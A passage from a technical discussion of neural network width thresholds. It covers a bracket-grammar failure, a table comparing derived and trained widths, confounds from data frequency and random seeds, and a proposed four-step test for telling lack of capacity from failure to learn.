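However, the wide network had not learned the grammar. The long test expressions contained no nested brackets, and the same network scored 0% on an expression as short as ((id)), where "id" stands for a variable. Checking an expression without brackets only requires checking that variables and operators alternate, which needs very little memory, so a shortage of dimensions is a poor explanation for the failures at widths 16 and 32. In the same paper, a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update from their neighbours, handled 500 tokens with a hidden size of 4, but this is not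 a fair comparison of widths because its grid grows with the square of the input length.

### Separating lack of room from failure to learn

Only the first two predictions in this table came from a derivation and matched what training found:

| Case | Derived width | Result in training | Other causes still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 rare tasks | i for task i | Matched, within the gaps between tested widths | None obvious |
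| Names, with filter | 11 | 11 | Number of functions |
| Names, without filter | 24 | Capable final layer from 32 | Precision, training |
| Distilling Pythia-410M | 1,065 | Threshold not tested | Too little training |
| Recognising sources | None | About 7,000 sources at width 64 | Depth of the MLP |
| Three-step reasoning | None | 99.6% from width 512 | Seeds, tuning, unfamiliar links |
| Long expressions | None | Success at width 64 | Seeds, tuning, choice of training data |

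The amount of data per task is a confound that is easy to miss, as with the large vocabularies in the counting experiments. Huang and colleagues varied width and data separately. Training ten times longer, which gave every task ten times as many examples, did not help the tasks that had failed to fit, but changing the tasks' relative frequencies at a fixed width changed which ones the network learned. Once training has converged in their linear networks, a task's share of the data affects whether it is learned, but the total number of examples does not. They suggest that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

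Better training can also change the threshold substantially. The smallest width known to work for addition fell as training methods improved, and logarithmic growth in the critical width for memorising facts appeared only after a thorough search for training settings. The random seed also affects whether training succeeds at a given width. If one run in ten succeeds, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

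A test that tells lack of room from failure to learn would start at a width where training fails:

1. Build a solution at that width, either by hand or by compressing a wider network that works, and run it at the precision used in training. If it does the task, lack of room is not the cause. If nobody can find one, the question stays open until someone proves a lower bound.
2. Compare the solution's loss on the full training mix with that of the trained network. If the trained network's loss is lower, training has found a better use for the dimensions, as with the rare tasks.
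3. Start training from the solution with the usual recipe. If the network keeps it, the recipe can maintain the solution but did not find it from a random start. If the network loses it despite its lower loss, the learning rate, the weight decay or the noise in training is probably too high for such a precise solution.
4. Train from many random starts, with a separate search for the best settings at every width. Keep the depth and the number of examples per task constant, and continue until the loss has stopped falling for much longer than any delayed jump seen at larger widths.

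The first step is already done for the widest student in the distillation experiment, because the teacher's weights are a known solution. For Kim's network at width 24, researchers could fix the final layer to a rescaled moment-curve solution and train only the layers before it. If the loss then fell close to zero, the original training failed because it did not find a suitable final layer. If the loss stayed high, the likely obstacles would be numerical precision or the earlier layers, which have to compute a suitable list of 24 numbers for every set of allowed names.
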